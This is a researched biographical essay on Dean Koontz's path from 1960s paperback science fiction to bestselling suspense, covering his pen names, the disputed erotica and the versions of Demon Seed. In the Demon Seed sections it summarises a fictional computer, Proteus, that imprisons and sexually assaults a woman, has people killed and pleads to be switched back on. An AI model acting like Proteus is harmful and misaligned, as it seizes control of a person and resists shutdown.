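# Dean Koontz's career from 1960s science fiction to bestselling suspense

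## Koontz's own account of how he became a writer, 1963 to 1969

Dean Koontz (born 1945) is an American novelist who writes mainly suspense. His books have sold more than 500 million copies in 38 languages, according to *About Dean*, the biography on his website. Histories of fiction about dangerous machines mention him for one book, *Demon Seed* (1973), in which an intelligent computer called Proteus imprisons a woman. MGM filmed it in 1977 with Julie Christie, and a 1998 *Publishers Weekly* profile of Koontz called the novel "a prescient tale about artificial intelligence". When the novel came out, Koontz had been publishing science fiction for five years, mostly in cheap paperbacks, and was still far from being a bestselling author.

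Nearly everything known about how Koontz started as a writer comes from Koontz himself, and he told most of it decades later, when he was already famous. He has described his career in interviews and on his website. Bibliographies show what he published, when, and under which name, and readers can compare the 1973 and 1997 versions of *Demon Seed*. Sales figures and his editors' and publishers' comments to reporters provide further evidence. Most of this evidence is missing for the years before his first novel in 1968.

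The main biography also draws on Koontz's own account. Katherine Ramsland, a writer with a master's degree in clinical psychology, published *Dean Koontz: A Writer's Biography* in 1997. The publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, calls the book authorized and mentions hundreds of hours of interviews with Koontz. Library Journal's reviewer, whose notice AbeBooks reprints, wrote that Koontz cooperated but that the biography is not authorized. His cooperation matters more here than whether the book was authorized. Ramsland also interviewed his family and acquaintances, but the reviewer in The Bedlam Files' *Dean Koontz* found the book thorough and "too fawning toward its subject". Where Ramsland and Koontz agree, Koontz is therefore often the only source.

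### Shippensburg and "The Kittens"

Koontz grew up poor in Pennsylvania, with a father he describes as a violent alcoholic. He told Publishers Weekly that books took him "out of that awful house", and he learned from reading that other families did not live like his. By eight he was writing stories, stapling them into hand-drawn covers and selling them to relatives for a nickel.

Koontz finished high school in 1963 and worked a couple of jobs to pay his way through Shippensburg State College, now Shippensburg University, in southern Pennsylvania. *Koontz's "Odd Thomas" does not disappoint* (Amoriello, 2014), a review in the university's student newspaper, calls him an alumnus. In a tribute in Strange Horizons, the writer Ed Gorman remembers Koontz passing through Iowa on his way home from collecting an honorary doctorate at Shippensburg. A reference entry, *Koontz, Dean R(ay) 1945-*, dates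 the doctorate to 1989.

At college Koontz wrote "The Kittens", a short story that won the Atlantic Monthly's contest for college students in 1966. He has opened his official biography with the prize ever since, and retellings have exaggerated it a little. Lovett-Graff writes in *Koontz, Dean R. (1945—)* that the Atlantic published the story, but the bibliographies do not support this. *Kittens*, an entry on Collecting Koontz, a librarian's online catalogue of Koontz's editions, traces the story to The Reflector, a Shippensburg magazine, in the winter of 1965–66, and then to Readers & Writers for May–June 1966. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Koontz, Dean R* also lists the second appearance, but gives the magazine's name as Writers & Readers. The prize was a real distinction for a twenty-year-old, but the story appeared in much smaller magazines than the Atlantic.

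The contents page of Readers & Writers also contains one of the few descriptions of Koontz from the time. It introduces him as a twenty-year-old English major whose favourite authors are Ernest Hemingway, Ray Bradbury and Robert Heinlein, with Heinlein named as the master of science fiction. This fits his later statement that he read almost nothing but science fiction as a boy.

### The poverty programme

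Koontz's first job after college was with a federal anti-poverty programme in Saxton, Pennsylvania, a coal town whose mines had run out. The fullest account is in *Contemplating Evil*, a 1996 interview with the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

Local school districts ran the programme, and Koontz was to be a counsellor and tutor. The high school's teachers were supposed to choose very poor pupils with great potential, and he would work with them one at a time. The post began in September, but Koontz started in November and did not think to ask why it was still open. When the principal introduced him in the staff room, one teacher after another told him how brave he was. He then learned that the pupils had run his predecessor off the road and beaten him badly enough to put him in hospital.

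By Koontz's account, the teachers had used the programme to remove the worst discipline problems from their classrooms, and several of the pupils had police records. He says they responded well when he imposed discipline and expected them to keep to it. Koontz told Reason that he once fought for six weeks to get nine dollars' worth of books, that funds for the programme went into building gymnasiums, and that he became "absolutely convinced" some of the money ended up in people's pockets. He also came to blame the pupils' home lives. He remembered a boy, one of twelve or fourteen children, who sat all day doing nothing because his parents would not let him leave school. Koontz said the parents and the school both received payments for the boy as long as he attended.

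From this he concluded that public aid makes people dependent and takes away their reason to work. Reason's interviewers dated the change in his politics to around 1971. By his own description, he was from then on a liberal on civil rights, a conservative on defence and a "semi-libertarian" on everything else. He still wanted some kind of safety net, and he told the magazine that he supported the civil rights laws of the early 1960s.

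*About Dean* also mentions the assault on Koontz's predecessor, but it is Koontz's own website, so it does not independently confirm the story. Koontz inferred that money was missing because funds did not reach him and he could think of no other explanation. If he did change his mind in 1971, he did so some years after he left Saxton, so the job can hardly have been the only cause. One man's memory of one school year is weak evidence about federal poverty programmes, but it is better evidence about the novelist himself. Rambo (2024), in *Dean R. Koontz*, traces the distrust of government that runs through his later books to this job, and Koontz plainly made the same connection.

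### *Star Quest*

After Saxton, Koontz taught English at the high school in Mechanicsburg, a suburb of Harrisburg, and wrote at night and at weekends. His first professional science fiction story, "Soft Come the Dragons", came out in The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction in August 1967. His first novel, *Star Quest*, followed in 1968. It is a space adventure about a man named Tohm, who joins a band of hunted mutants while searching for the woman he lost to invaders.

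The book was a paperback original, with no earlier hardcover edition. It was half of an Ace Double, one of a line of paperbacks in which Ace Books, a New York publisher, bound two short novels together. Steve (2024), in *SF Diary Review*, identifies the volume as number H-70, with Emil Petaja's *Doom of the Green Planet* on the other side.

Koontz described the sale of *Star Quest* in a January 2018 interview with SYFY Wire for the book's fiftieth anniversary, excerpted in Collecting Koontz's *Dean Koontz on the 50th Anniversary of His First Novel, Star Quest* (2018). He wrote the novel over a summer between teaching jobs. He had no agent, so he mailed it to Ace, and Ace made an offer. The usual advance for half a Double was $1,500. Ace told Koontz that because his novel was short, the author of the other half would have to get $1,750, leaving him $1,250. He had never sold a book before,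 and he accepted.

Some years later Koontz ran into the other author and teased him about the $250. The man was baffled, because Ace had told him that *his* was the shorter book and had paid him $1,250 as well. If that is right, Ace paid $2,500 for a volume that should have cost it $3,000.

Koontz is the only source for this story. He does not name the other writer, though it would have to be Petaja. He adds that in the printed book the other novel did not look much longer than his own, which anyone with a copy of H-70 can check. His statement that he had no agent has some support. Publishers Weekly, in an account of his representation over the years, reports that he hired his first agency in 1970.

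Koontz had already sent manuscripts to that agency, Scott Meredith, though he leaves this out when he talks about *Star Quest*. Barry Malzberg, who later became a science fiction writer and a friend of Koontz, told Publishers Weekly that he worked there in 1965 as a "fee man", reading manuscripts that unknown writers paid the agency to assess. Two of them were novels by Koontz, which Malzberg "rather liked" but turned down.

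Koontz says in the interview that *Star Quest* was the first book he sold and never calls it the first he wrote, so his account and Malzberg's can both be true. But Malzberg's version changes the picture of a young teacher who tries a novel one summer and sells it. In that version, Koontz had already finished at least two novels at nineteen or twenty, while he was still at college, and each was rejected. This also fits badly with Koontz's remark to the interviewer in Stafford, in *A Conversation With Dean Koontz on Giving Yourself Five Years*, that he began writing in 1968. That was the year he began publishing novels. Malzberg was recalling this by telephone more than thirty years later, so the exact year may be off, but he had no obvious reason to invent a story in which he passed over a future bestseller.

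### When did all this happen?

Koontz rarely gives dates, and the ones in circulation conflict. *Koontz, Dean R(ay) 1945-* places him in the poverty programme in 1966–67 and teaching high school English from 1967 to 1969. Some other biographical summaries have him graduating in 1967, which fits the usual four years of college after he left high school in 1963. The 1966 start and the 1967 graduation can't both be right if Saxton was his first job after graduation, as *About Dean* says.

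The college yearbooks don't settle when Koontz graduated. The librarian who compiled the bibliography checked them in the university archives, as he describes in Collecting Koontz's *Achievement Unlocked* (2017). Koontz appears in the 1964 volume but not in those for 1965, 1966 or 1967, which cover both years in which he might have graduated.

The rest of the chronology fits 1966 better. According to *About Dean*, he was a senior when he won the Atlantic prize, which dates from that year. If he started at Saxton in November 1966, a few weeks after his wedding on 15 October, the summer between his two jobs was that of 1967, which left Ace enough time to publish *Star Quest* in 1968. He would then have begun at Mechanicsburg in autumn 1967, and the year and a half he says he taught there would have ended early in 1969. If he started at Saxton in November 1967, he would have had to write the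 novel in the summer of 1968 and see it published before the end of the year. His year and a half of teaching would also have run into 1970, by which time, according to Lovett-Graff and the other reference entry, he was writing full time. He may have finished his courses in 1966 and taken the degree with the class of 1967, which would reconcile the accounts, but this is a guess.

### Gerda's offer

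In 1966, Koontz married Gerda Cerra, whom he had first dated in high school. The best-known episode in his account is the offer she made while he was teaching at Mechanicsburg. According to *About Dean*, she told him, "I'll support you for five years", and said that if he could not make it as a writer in that time, he never would. He told Stafford that the idea was hers, that he tried unsuccessfully to bargain her up to seven years, and that failure would have meant going back to teaching.

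Sources differ on whether Gerda made the offer before or after Koontz's first novel. According to an abstract by Penn State's libraries in Collecting Koontz's *Literary and Cultural Heritage Map of Pennsylvania* (2014), her support made *Star Quest* possible. Publishers Weekly puts the offer after the book's publication. Koontz has been vague. He told Stafford that he had sold some stories by then and "might have sold a paperback novel for not much money". In an interview with the podcast This Is Horror in early 2026, he spoke as if he took up short science fiction novels only after the five years had begun.

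Publishers Weekly's order is almost certainly right. *Star Quest* came out in 1968, and Koontz left teaching in 1969. By then, according to Lovett-Graff, he had sold twenty short stories and three short novels. The bibliography in the other reference entry also lists three novels by the end of that year: *Star Quest*, *The Fall of the Dream Machine* and *Fear That Man*. Gerda was therefore backing a writer who already sold regularly, but for very little. If $1,250 was typical, three novels would have brought in less than $4,000. Koontz told Stafford that he was working at "basically the bottom of the market".

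In the official version, the bet had succeeded by the end of the five years, when Gerda, who had a background in accounting, gave up her job to run the business side of his writing. Rambo, however, writes that fifteen years passed before Koontz's books fully supported them both. Koontz told This Is Horror that in those first years he had lacked the confidence to try anything more ambitious, that worry about money pushed him from science fiction into Gothic romances, and that he took a couple of years to see that paperback originals written to strict genre formats were a dead end. *Demon Seed*, a paperback original, came out in 1973, a year before Gerda's five years ended, counting from 1969.

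## What the publication record shows: science fiction and ten pen names

Koontz wrote science fiction fast. The selected list of his works in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* has 17 science fiction novels from *Star Quest* in 1968 to *Demon Seed* in 1973, including five in 1970 and five in 1972. It lists three more from 1975, for a total of 20. *Koontz, Dean R(ay) 1945-* lists the same novels except *Invasion*, which Koontz published under a pen name.

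Some sources give higher totals. The encyclopedia's own article credits him with at least twenty more science fiction novels in the five years after *Star Quest*, but its list does not support that figure. Publishers Weekly counts 24 novels under his own name between 1968 and 1975. The reference entry lists only 20, including two that are not science fiction, the comic novel *Hanging On* and the crime novel *After the Last Race*. *Writer Knows His Place--at the Typewriter*, an early 1986 interview in the Los Angeles Times, gives a figure of "nearly 20" science fiction paperbacks, which is about right, but it wrongly calls *Demon Seed* his last science fiction novel and misdates it to 1972.

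All 17 novels up to *Demon Seed* were paperback originals. Seven publishers issued them, with Lancer publishing six and Ace five. Koontz's first hardcover science fiction novel was *Nightmare Journey*, which Putnam published in 1975.

### Five of the novels

*Star Quest* takes place during a centuries-old war between two powers, the Romaghins and the Setessins. According to the blog Coagulopath, a sentient tank called Jumbo Ten is fighting for the Romaghins when it realises that it is not a machine, because its brain came from the hero, a man named Tohm. Tohm later joins mutants who have learned to shift between universes and use this power to rid their own universe of the warring worlds. Steve reports that Koontz meant the book as an allegory in which the two enemies descend from the radical right and the radical left. On a first reading, Steve found the novel shallow but liked its picturesque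 style.

*The Fall of the Dream Machine* (1969) borrows its premise from Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who argued that electronic media were remaking society. In Steve's summary, a few performers act out their emotions, and electronic equipment lets the audience feel them directly. The entertainment, called Show, already controls the country's economy and is close to controlling its politics.

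In *Anti-Man* (1970), an android called Sam can heal the sick. The world is overpopulated and medicine no longer tries to prolong life, so the secret police order Sam's destruction, and one man kidnaps him and flees. This outline comes from Margins' *Anti-Man*, a page on a book-listing site. *xterminal's review* (2001) adds that the rescuer is a scientist and that Sam can also raise the dead, and judges the prose smoother than in much of Koontz's early work. The book had 142 pages and cost 60 cents. Koontz had expanded it from a short story, "The Mystery of His Flesh", according to Collecting Koontz's *Anti-Man*.

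*Beastchild*, also from 1970, brought Koontz his only Hugo nomination, in 1971. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugos, and the nomination was for a novella, not the full-length book that Lancer published. A small press, Charnel House, issued a restored text in 1992, so the Lancer edition presumably differed somewhat from what Koontz had written. The critic John Clute, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, pairs *Beastchild* with *Demon Seed* as stories about monstrous children, which he connects with the horror of finding something alien under human skin.

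*Nightmare Journey* is set 100,000 years in the future. An alien intelligence that people cannot understand has driven humanity back from the stars to Earth, where radioactivity has sped up mutation and provoked a religious backlash. Clute finds the novel overcomplicated but impressive.

Koontz had explored similar ideas before Proteus. His first novel opened with a machine that turned out to have a human brain, and two years later he wrote about an artificial man whom the state wanted dismantled. Clute finds mutants, cyborgs and robots throughout the early books.

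### What critics made of them

Science fiction magazines reviewed at least some of these novels when they were new. Collecting Koontz's *Removed Reviews* (2010) lists a review of *The Dark Symphony* by Joanna Russ in The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, and one of *A Darkness in My Soul* in Galaxy.

Clute writes that Koontz stretched the boundaries of human identity "cruelly and effectively" and often rose above the stock plots he seemed to be following. But Clute also finds the darkness of the imagery and style forced, and calls the effect of Koontz's work over his whole career "oddly diffuse".

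Barry Malzberg, the friend who had turned down Koontz's student novels, thinks more highly of the science fiction. He told Publishers Weekly that Koontz "could have been a great science fiction writer" and gave up just as his work was becoming truly dark and original. Malzberg had a stake in that work, having published a story by Koontz and commissioned one of his last science fiction novels. But Clute unintentionally gives him some support, since the two early novels he describes most fully, *Nightmare Journey* and *Invasion*, both date from 1975. Readers who came to Koontz for suspense tend to prefer his later work. One, commenting under Steve's review of *Star Quest*, found the early science fiction pedestrian and thought Koontz became readable only when he began to combine genres.

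### Gothics, then suspense

Koontz first moved from science fiction to gothic romance. Lancer published five of his gothics between 1971 and 1973 under the name Deanna Dwyer. He wrote these for money, but he describes his turn to suspense as a conversion. In 1972 he came across the suspense novels of John D. MacDonald, an American crime writer. "I read 34 of his novels in 30 days," he told Publishers Weekly, "and then all I wanted to be was a suspense writer." That same year, Random House published his first hardcover, *Chase*, a suspense novel under the name K. R. Dwyer.

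If MacDonald inspired *Chase*, Koontz must have read the 34 novels, written his own, sold it and seen it in print within twelve months. He wrote quickly enough for that, but he may have read MacDonald a little earlier than he remembers.

By 1973 Koontz had already decided to write something other than science fiction, but he was still publishing it. He published seven novels that year under four names, according to the dates in the reference entry. Three were science fiction, among them *Demon Seed*. The other four were a crime novel by "Brian Coffey", the second K. R. Dwyer novel, a gothic and *Hanging On*.

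### The ten names

Koontz acknowledges ten pen names. The genres below come from Publishers Weekly, and each example is the first novel he published under that name.

| Pen name | Genre | First novel | Year | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deanna Dwyer | Gothic romance | *Demon Child* | 1971 | 5 |
| K. R. Dwyer | Suspense | *Chase* | 1972 | 3 |
| Brian Coffey | Crime and suspense | *Blood Risk* | 1973 | 5 |
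| Anthony North | Thriller | *Strike Deep* | 1974 | 1 |
| John Hill | Science fiction | *The Long Sleep* | 1975 | 1 |
| Aaron Wolfe | Science fiction | *Invasion* | 1975 | 1 |
| David Axton | Adventure | *Prison of Ice* | 1976 | 1 |
| Leigh Nichols | Romantic suspense | *The Key to Midnight* | 1979 | 5 |
| Owen West | Horror | *The Funhouse* | 1980 | 2 |
| Richard Paige | Romantic suspense | *The Door to December* | 1985 | 1 |

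That makes 25 novels, the last of them *Shadowfires*, by Leigh Nichols, in 1987.

He did not always acknowledge so many pen names. In the 1986 interview, the Los Angeles Times reported that he had written 19 novels under five names: Coffey, West, K. R. Dwyer, Wolfe and Nichols. Those five account for only 15 novels up to that date. Adding the single books by North, Hill, Axton and Paige gives 19. It may be a coincidence, but Koontz seems to have counted every pen-name novel except Deanna Dwyer's five gothics.

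In *The Murder of a Pen Name*, an essay on his website, Koontz gives two reasons for his pen names. Publishers believed critics would dismiss anyone who wrote several books a year, so they wanted other names on the extra books. They also wanted a new name whenever a writer left his original genre. The trade called this risk "negative crossover", which Rambo explains as work in a new genre that puts off a writer's existing readers and fails to win new ones.

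The argument is plausible, but Koontz had published his science fiction under his own name and much of his early suspense under pen names, so following it meant that the suspense did little for his own reputation. He told Publishers Weekly that reviewers were still introducing him as a science fiction writer six or eight years after he left the genre.

Koontz wrote the novelization of *The Funhouse* under the pen name Owen West. Jove, a paperback publisher, held the book rights to the screenplay and wanted to build up a new name in horror. Koontz was becoming known for suspense and did not want the horror label, so he wrote the book as West and signed up for two more. By the time he delivered the third, his own name was selling better, so he and the publisher dropped West and issued the book as Koontz's *Darkfall* (1984). They also changed its title from *The Pit*, which would have given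 reviewers too easy a joke.

### *Invasion*

Koontz wrote *Invasion*, a novel about a hostile alien, in a free week for $1,500. In 1975, Malzberg was commissioning four books for a Harlequin programme devoted to first novels when one of the authors dropped out. He asked Koontz, who had already published more than two dozen novels, to fill the gap under the pseudonym "Aaron Wolfe". Malzberg told Publishers Weekly that his only edit was to remove one comma, on page 176. The original was about 55,000 words long, so Koontz must have averaged nearly 8,000 words a day. Rumours later spread that Wolfe was Stephen King.

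Koontz's 1972 manual *Writing Popular Fiction* mentions a work of his called *Cold Terror*, a title that never appeared in print. According to Collecting Koontz's *Appendix C*, Koontz crossed out that title and wrote in *Invasion* when he reviewed the bibliography's material on unpublished works. If his correction is right, he had at least the idea for the novel, and perhaps some pages, three years before Malzberg's call. Malzberg could vouch for when the manuscript arrived, but not for whether Koontz had started from nothing.

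### The books he disowns

Collectors have attributed many more books to Koontz than these 25 novels. Most of the disputed titles are erotic paperbacks, about thirty of them, from around 1970, many published by Cameo. ISFDB's *Author:Dean R. Koontz*, a comments page in an online science fiction database, sets out the case for his authorship.

Its main evidence is a column called "Dean's Drive", published under Koontz's name in the June 1971 issue of Energumen, a fanzine (an amateur magazine by and for science fiction readers). The writer says he produced thirty erotic books in 1970 and names one of them, *Thirteen and Ready*, by "Ann Griffin". Another Griffin book, *Protest Ball*, gives the author's address as Harrisburg, where the Koontzes were living. "Ann Griffin" is also one of five names in the dedication of *Demon Child*, the first Deanna Dwyer gothic, and all five first names match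 those of Cameo authors. Copyright records reportedly list Koontz's wife, Gerda, as the owner of several of the books.

Koontz answers most of this in *Facts for Collectors*, a page on his website, where he says he used no secret pen names. He says the fanzine pieces were forged by a man he had once worked with, identified only as "X", who wrote letters and articles in Koontz's name from 1969 until at least the early 1970s and confessed in writing in 1991. Koontz is saving the man's name for his memoirs. He also says that the copyright office registers submissions without checking them, and that he and Gerda have filed affidavits disowning the books.

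He admits a connection with four of the disputed titles. In 1969 he sold a small publisher two works of non-fiction and two novels, *Hung* and *Tiger 650*. By his account, the publisher had them rewritten until they bore little resemblance to what he had submitted. *Hung* was published under the name "Leonard Chris", and *Tiger 650* became *Bounce Girl*, credited to Dean and Gerda Koontz. The page quotes a contract in which the publisher took responsibility for the added material.

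Both sides have something to gain. The evidence on the database page comes from an online bookseller, and an obscure paperback is worth more if Koontz wrote it. Koontz has a reputation to protect. The forgery claim is hard to test while X is unnamed. Several of the disputed letters involve the novelist Piers Anthony, who has commented on the matter in print and in an email to Michael Sauers, the librarian behind Collecting Koontz. Koontz himself says he wrote a few letters and articles for fanzines in his first couple of years, so some of the pieces under his name may be genuine. Forgery also can't explain the dedication in *Demon Child*, a novel Koontz acknowledges, though the dedication might be a private joke or a greeting to friends.

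His own manuals are more awkward for him. *Writing Popular Fiction* has a chapter on erotica and, according to the database page, refers to the Ann Griffin name. The television writer Buzz Dixon, in *Dean R. Koontz Is A Hack (Part 3 of 5)*, treats that manual as a plain confession. Koontz replies that his friend Robert Hoskins, an editor, ghost-wrote the chapter because Koontz had little or no experience of the genre. But that does not explain the sentence "Like many writers, I did some pornography too" in *How to Write Best Selling Fiction*, which Koontz published in 1981. By the account on his own website, that book was mostly new material.

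Koontz probably wrote some erotica, as he said himself in 1981, but he might have meant only *Hung* and *Bounce Girl*. Writing thirty more books in 1970, on top of that year's five science fiction novels, would have meant finishing one about every ten days. *Invasion* makes that pace less absurd than it sounds, but the case lacks a manuscript, contract or record of payment that ties him to any of the other titles.

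### Old books in new versions

Koontz bought back the rights to many of his early books, so he could choose which to reissue. The reissues under his own name began in 1985 with *Shattered*, a K. R. Dwyer novel. He left the work he thought weaker out of print, including most of the science fiction. When he changed publishers in 1992, the rumoured figure for the paperback rights to seven old novels was $10 million to $12 million, which Koontz told the Los Angeles Times was "pretty close" (*Newport Beach 'Titan of Terror' Cuts Big Deal*, 1992).

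In the 1990s he began to rewrite the books as well. In Publishers Weekly's *Making the Past Perfect* (1998), he says he meant only to "spruce up" *Invasion*, but the new opening was so much stronger that the rest no longer matched it. The result, *Winter Moon* (1994), runs to 135,000 words and keeps no lines from the original. He shortened *The Key to Midnight* for its 1995 edition, cutting 30,000 words and adding about 5,000, according to his afterword as summarised in Author Wars' *The Key to Midnight*. *Prison of Ice* became *Icebound* in the same year.

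No contract required the revisions, and Koontz got no extra money for them. He admitted that "ego, no question" was one motive, but his main reason was that the originals were not good enough to sell at eight dollars. When asked about readers who might miss the old *Invasion*, he doubted that it was much of a loss to literature.

Koontz's rewriting makes it harder to tell what he foresaw and when. In 2020, for example, a reader posted a photograph of a page from *The Eyes of Darkness* that described a virus called "Wuhan-400", made in a laboratory outside the Chinese city of Wuhan. Because the novel dates from 1981, people shared the post as proof that Koontz had predicted Covid-19 almost forty years ahead.

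In the 1981 edition, by "Leigh Nichols", the virus is called "Gorki-400", after the Russian city of Gorki, and Wuhan is not mentioned. Snopes, in *Was Coronavirus Predicted in a 1981 Dean Koontz Novel?*, could at first establish only that the name had changed by 2008. Whitehead, in *China wasn't original villain in book 'predicting' coronavirus outbreak*, traced the change to the 1989 hardcover, the first edition under Koontz's own name, which matches the encyclopedia's list. Koontz confirmed the change to Ius (2020), in *Did Dean Koontz Predict a Global Pandemic?*: "the Soviet was gone, so I just changed it to Wuhan". The Soviet Union actually lasted until 1991, but by 1989 the Cold War was ending and a Russian villain had begun to look dated.

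Unlike Covid-19, the virus in the novel is a weapon that kills everyone it infects within 24 hours, as Full Fact's *These quotes "predicting" coronavirus are from two different books* points out. Koontz told Ius that the novel isn't about a pandemic.

The list in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction swaps the dates of two novels, giving 1986 for *Hideaway* and 1992 for *Strangers*. A 1986 Los Angeles Times interview describes *Strangers* as about to go on sale, and the reference entry dates *Hideaway* to 1992. A correct date for *Demon Seed* doesn't fully identify the text, because the version sold since 1997 is different from the one Bantam published in 1973.

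## Demon Seed: the two versions compared, and the film that sold the book

Some of the credit people give the 1973 *Demon Seed* is based on the 1997 rewrite. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Demon Seed* (2018), for example, credits the 1973 book with starting the kind of horror story in which a smart house traps its occupant. But its plot summary has the computer working over the internet and narrating the story, and both details come from the rewrite. The original may still deserve the credit, since Proteus shuts Susan in her house in both versions.

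### *House of Night*

Koontz wrote the book in 1972 under the title *House of Night*, according to *DEMON SEED From the Author* (2010), an essay on his website. The publisher at Bantam thought this sounded like a gothic romance, and the editor thought it sounded like a novel about a brothel. The publisher's reaction was reasonable, since Koontz was writing gothics for Lancer at about that time. Koontz no longer remembers where the title *Demon Seed* came from.

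He may have finished the book earlier than he remembers. Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed* quotes a passage from "Dean's Drive", the fanzine column that is part of the dispute over Koontz's erotica. Its writer has just finished an "experimental sf novel" called *House of Night* and is looking for a buyer. If the passage comes from the June 1971 column, the novel was finished before 1972.

In the same passage, the writer complains that he can't stand writing pornography any more, so it matters who wrote the column. If Koontz's forger wrote it, he knew the title of a novel that no publisher had yet bought. He could have heard the title from Koontz, but the simpler explanation is that Koontz wrote the column.

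Bantam published the novel in June 1973, at 182 pages and 95 cents.

### The 1973 story

Susan Abramson lives alone in a mansion she inherited. Her father died when she was a child, an uncle molested her, and she has grown up afraid of men and rarely goes out. A computer runs the house. Collecting Koontz quotes Valerie Broege's essay on sex and technology in science fiction, which describes the computer as Susan's "father-lover", designed to make her feel safe, happy and able to rely on it.

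In the 1973 novel, Proteus is probably an experimental computer that takes over the house's computer. Broege describes two separate machines, as do the film and the rewrite. The Bedlam Files review, which gives the fullest account of the 1973 plot, treats Proteus as the house's own computer, which has become conscious.

When Susan notices that the house is behaving strangely, Proteus tells her that it is becoming conscious and that she is to bear its child. It seals the doors and windows. Proteus wants a son so that it can put its knowledge and personality into a flesh-and-blood body. According to The Bedlam Files, it also wants to found a new race of computerised humans.

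Proteus uses metal tendrils to examine Susan against her will and then, about halfway through the book, to rape her and make her pregnant. It also uses hypnotic suggestion to make her perform sexual acts for it. Proteus tells the reader that it gave her pleasure, but this is still rape. When a man who has been stalking Susan for weeks comes to the house to harass her, Proteus crushes him to death.

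The pregnancy ends in a miscarriage, and Proteus makes Susan pregnant a second time. By now it is infatuated with her and plans to use the child's body to have sex with her.

Critics describe the ending differently. Broege writes that Susan damages Proteus badly enough to get free, while The Bedlam Files complains of an implausible last-minute rescue. Both could be right if Susan breaks the machine's hold on her before help arrives.

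### What the film changed

MGM's film, directed by Donald Cammell from a screenplay by Robert Jaffe and Roger O. Hirson, opened on 1 April 1977. In the film, Susan, played by Julie Christie, is a child psychologist who has lost a young daughter, and her estranged husband, Alex Harris, is the scientist who built Proteus. His employers want Proteus to find minerals under the sea, but it objects to the damage this would do. According to the *Demon Seed* film entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Proteus gets into Alex's automated home through a terminal that was overlooked when all the others were shut down. Instead of the novel's tendrils, it has a shape-changing metal polyhedron, which it uses to kill one of Alex's colleagues.

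The film's biggest change is that Proteus wins. The child is born alive, looks like Susan's dead daughter and speaks in Proteus's voice. Sherman (2026) objects in *Julie Christie bears the Demon Seed* that the filmmakers take Proteus's side, and that giving Susan her daughter back plays down the horror of the rape. The encyclopedia calls the film a "Luddite variation of the Frankenstein theme" and classes it as horror more than science fiction.

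Koontz thought the film "good, solid" and Julie Christie a first-rate choice. *Publishers Weekly* called it a hit, but Koontz says it did mediocre business, and he blames the studio. The film opened less than two months before *Star Wars*, but Koontz says executives had decided late on that science fiction films never made money. He says they therefore kept the advertising budget small and replaced a classy poster with a sleazy campaign that hinted at a naked Christie.

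Koontz tells this story for laughs, but a San Francisco newspaper critic made the same complaint in April 1977, writing that it was foolish to sell such a film as horror. The commonly quoted box-office figure is about $2 million, which suggests the film was not a hit.

Koontz remembers with some satisfaction that some critics also found the film ridiculous because a scientist in it has a computer at home. The Bedlam Files says this complaint was made about the novel in 1973, but in his essay Koontz attributes it to the film's critics.

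### Two million paperbacks

The first printing of *Demon Seed* apparently met demand for almost four years. Collecting Koontz lists the second printing as the tie-in edition of April 1977, priced at $1.75, with photographs from the film on both covers. By then the novel was so obscure that the magazine Science Fiction Review mistook it for a novelization of the film and corrected the error in the next issue. Author Wars' *Demon Seed* records that the first British edition, a 70p paperback from Corgi, was also a tie-in, and lists another Bantam printing at $1.95.

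Koontz says the paperback sold nearly two million copies worldwide in one year because of the film. The Bedlam Files rounds this up to two million and calls the book his first bestseller. The figure seems to come from Koontz alone. The new printings and the British edition suggest strong sales, but not how strong. If the film's $2 million box-office figure is also right, the book may have had more buyers than the film had American ticket-buyers, since a ticket then cost a little over two dollars. That is possible, but the $2 million may be only the distributor's share of ticket sales.

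Koontz says the sales of *Demon Seed* did little for his next book because few of those readers came back, which he puts down to how young and ignorant he was when he wrote it. But many of them had presumably bought the book because of the film, and his next novel under his own name, *The Vision*, was about a clairvoyant who helps the police find murderers. The film had made his name recognisable, at least to reviewers. Kirkus Reviews, which called *The Vision* "bottom-drawer drivel" in November 1977, introduced him as "the author of Demon Seed".

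### The 1997 rewrite

When Berkley was preparing to reissue *Demon Seed*, Koontz reread it for the first time in a quarter of a century. He decided it was "more a clever idea than it was a novel" and that its once up-to-date technology was now antique, so he rewrote the whole book. Berkley published the new version in July 1997 as a 301-page paperback at $7.50, and Headline issued it in hardcover in Britain.

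| | 1973 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator | Susan's side of the story alternates with first-person passages by Proteus | Proteus alone, speaking after its defeat |
| Susan | Susan Abramson, a fearful recluse who becomes defiant | Susan Harris, also a recluse, but a successful virtual reality designer who resists from the start |
| Proteus's physical means | Metal tendrils | Shenk, a convict whose body it controls |
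| Technology | A computer-run house | The same, with the internet, virtual reality and genetic engineering |
| Tone | Horror, with no humour | Horror and dry comedy |
| Ending | Susan damages Proteus and gets free, with a last-minute rescue | Susan pulls the plugs and kills Shenk, and Proteus's narration breaks off in mid-sentence |

SFBook's *Demon Seed* confirms the change of narrator. The most detailed guide to the rest of the 1997 plot is Gorshin's chapter-by-chapter *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’* (2025).

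Koontz took some of the new version from the film. Susan's surname is now Harris, and her former husband, Alex, built Proteus, which was first called Adam Two. Proteus addresses much of the book to him from the dark, begging to be switched on again. It got into Susan's house through a computer that Alex had left in the basement. It took over Alfred, the system that runs the house, read Susan's electronic diary and says it fell in love with her. It had also considered several film stars, especially Winona Ryder.

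Susan named Alfred after her father, who sexually abused her throughout her childhood. To deal with the memories, she designed a virtual reality therapy in which she is a child again and defies him. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, she has never dared to run the scenario based on his threats to kill her if she resisted. Finally going through it gives her the courage to attack Proteus.

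Reviewers disagree most about Shenk. The Bedlam Files describes him as a "reanimated corpse". Gorshin says he is a living convict whom Proteus breaks out of prison, TV Tropes adds that he has experimental implants in his brain, and Sherman calls him a "mind-controlled human". The plot supports the three accounts in which he is alive, since Proteus hardly lets him eat or sleep and Susan kills him by cutting his throat.

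The Bedlam Files also wrongly says that Susan gets through the rewrite "unmolested". On Proteus's orders, Shenk beats her unconscious, and he and Proteus use medical instruments to make her pregnant. The pregnancy advances so fast that she looks six months along after four weeks. The rewrite does leave out the prolonged sexual abuse of the 1973 version. It also changes the murder victim to Fritz Arling, a loyal employee whom Proteus lets Shenk kill with a meat cleaver.

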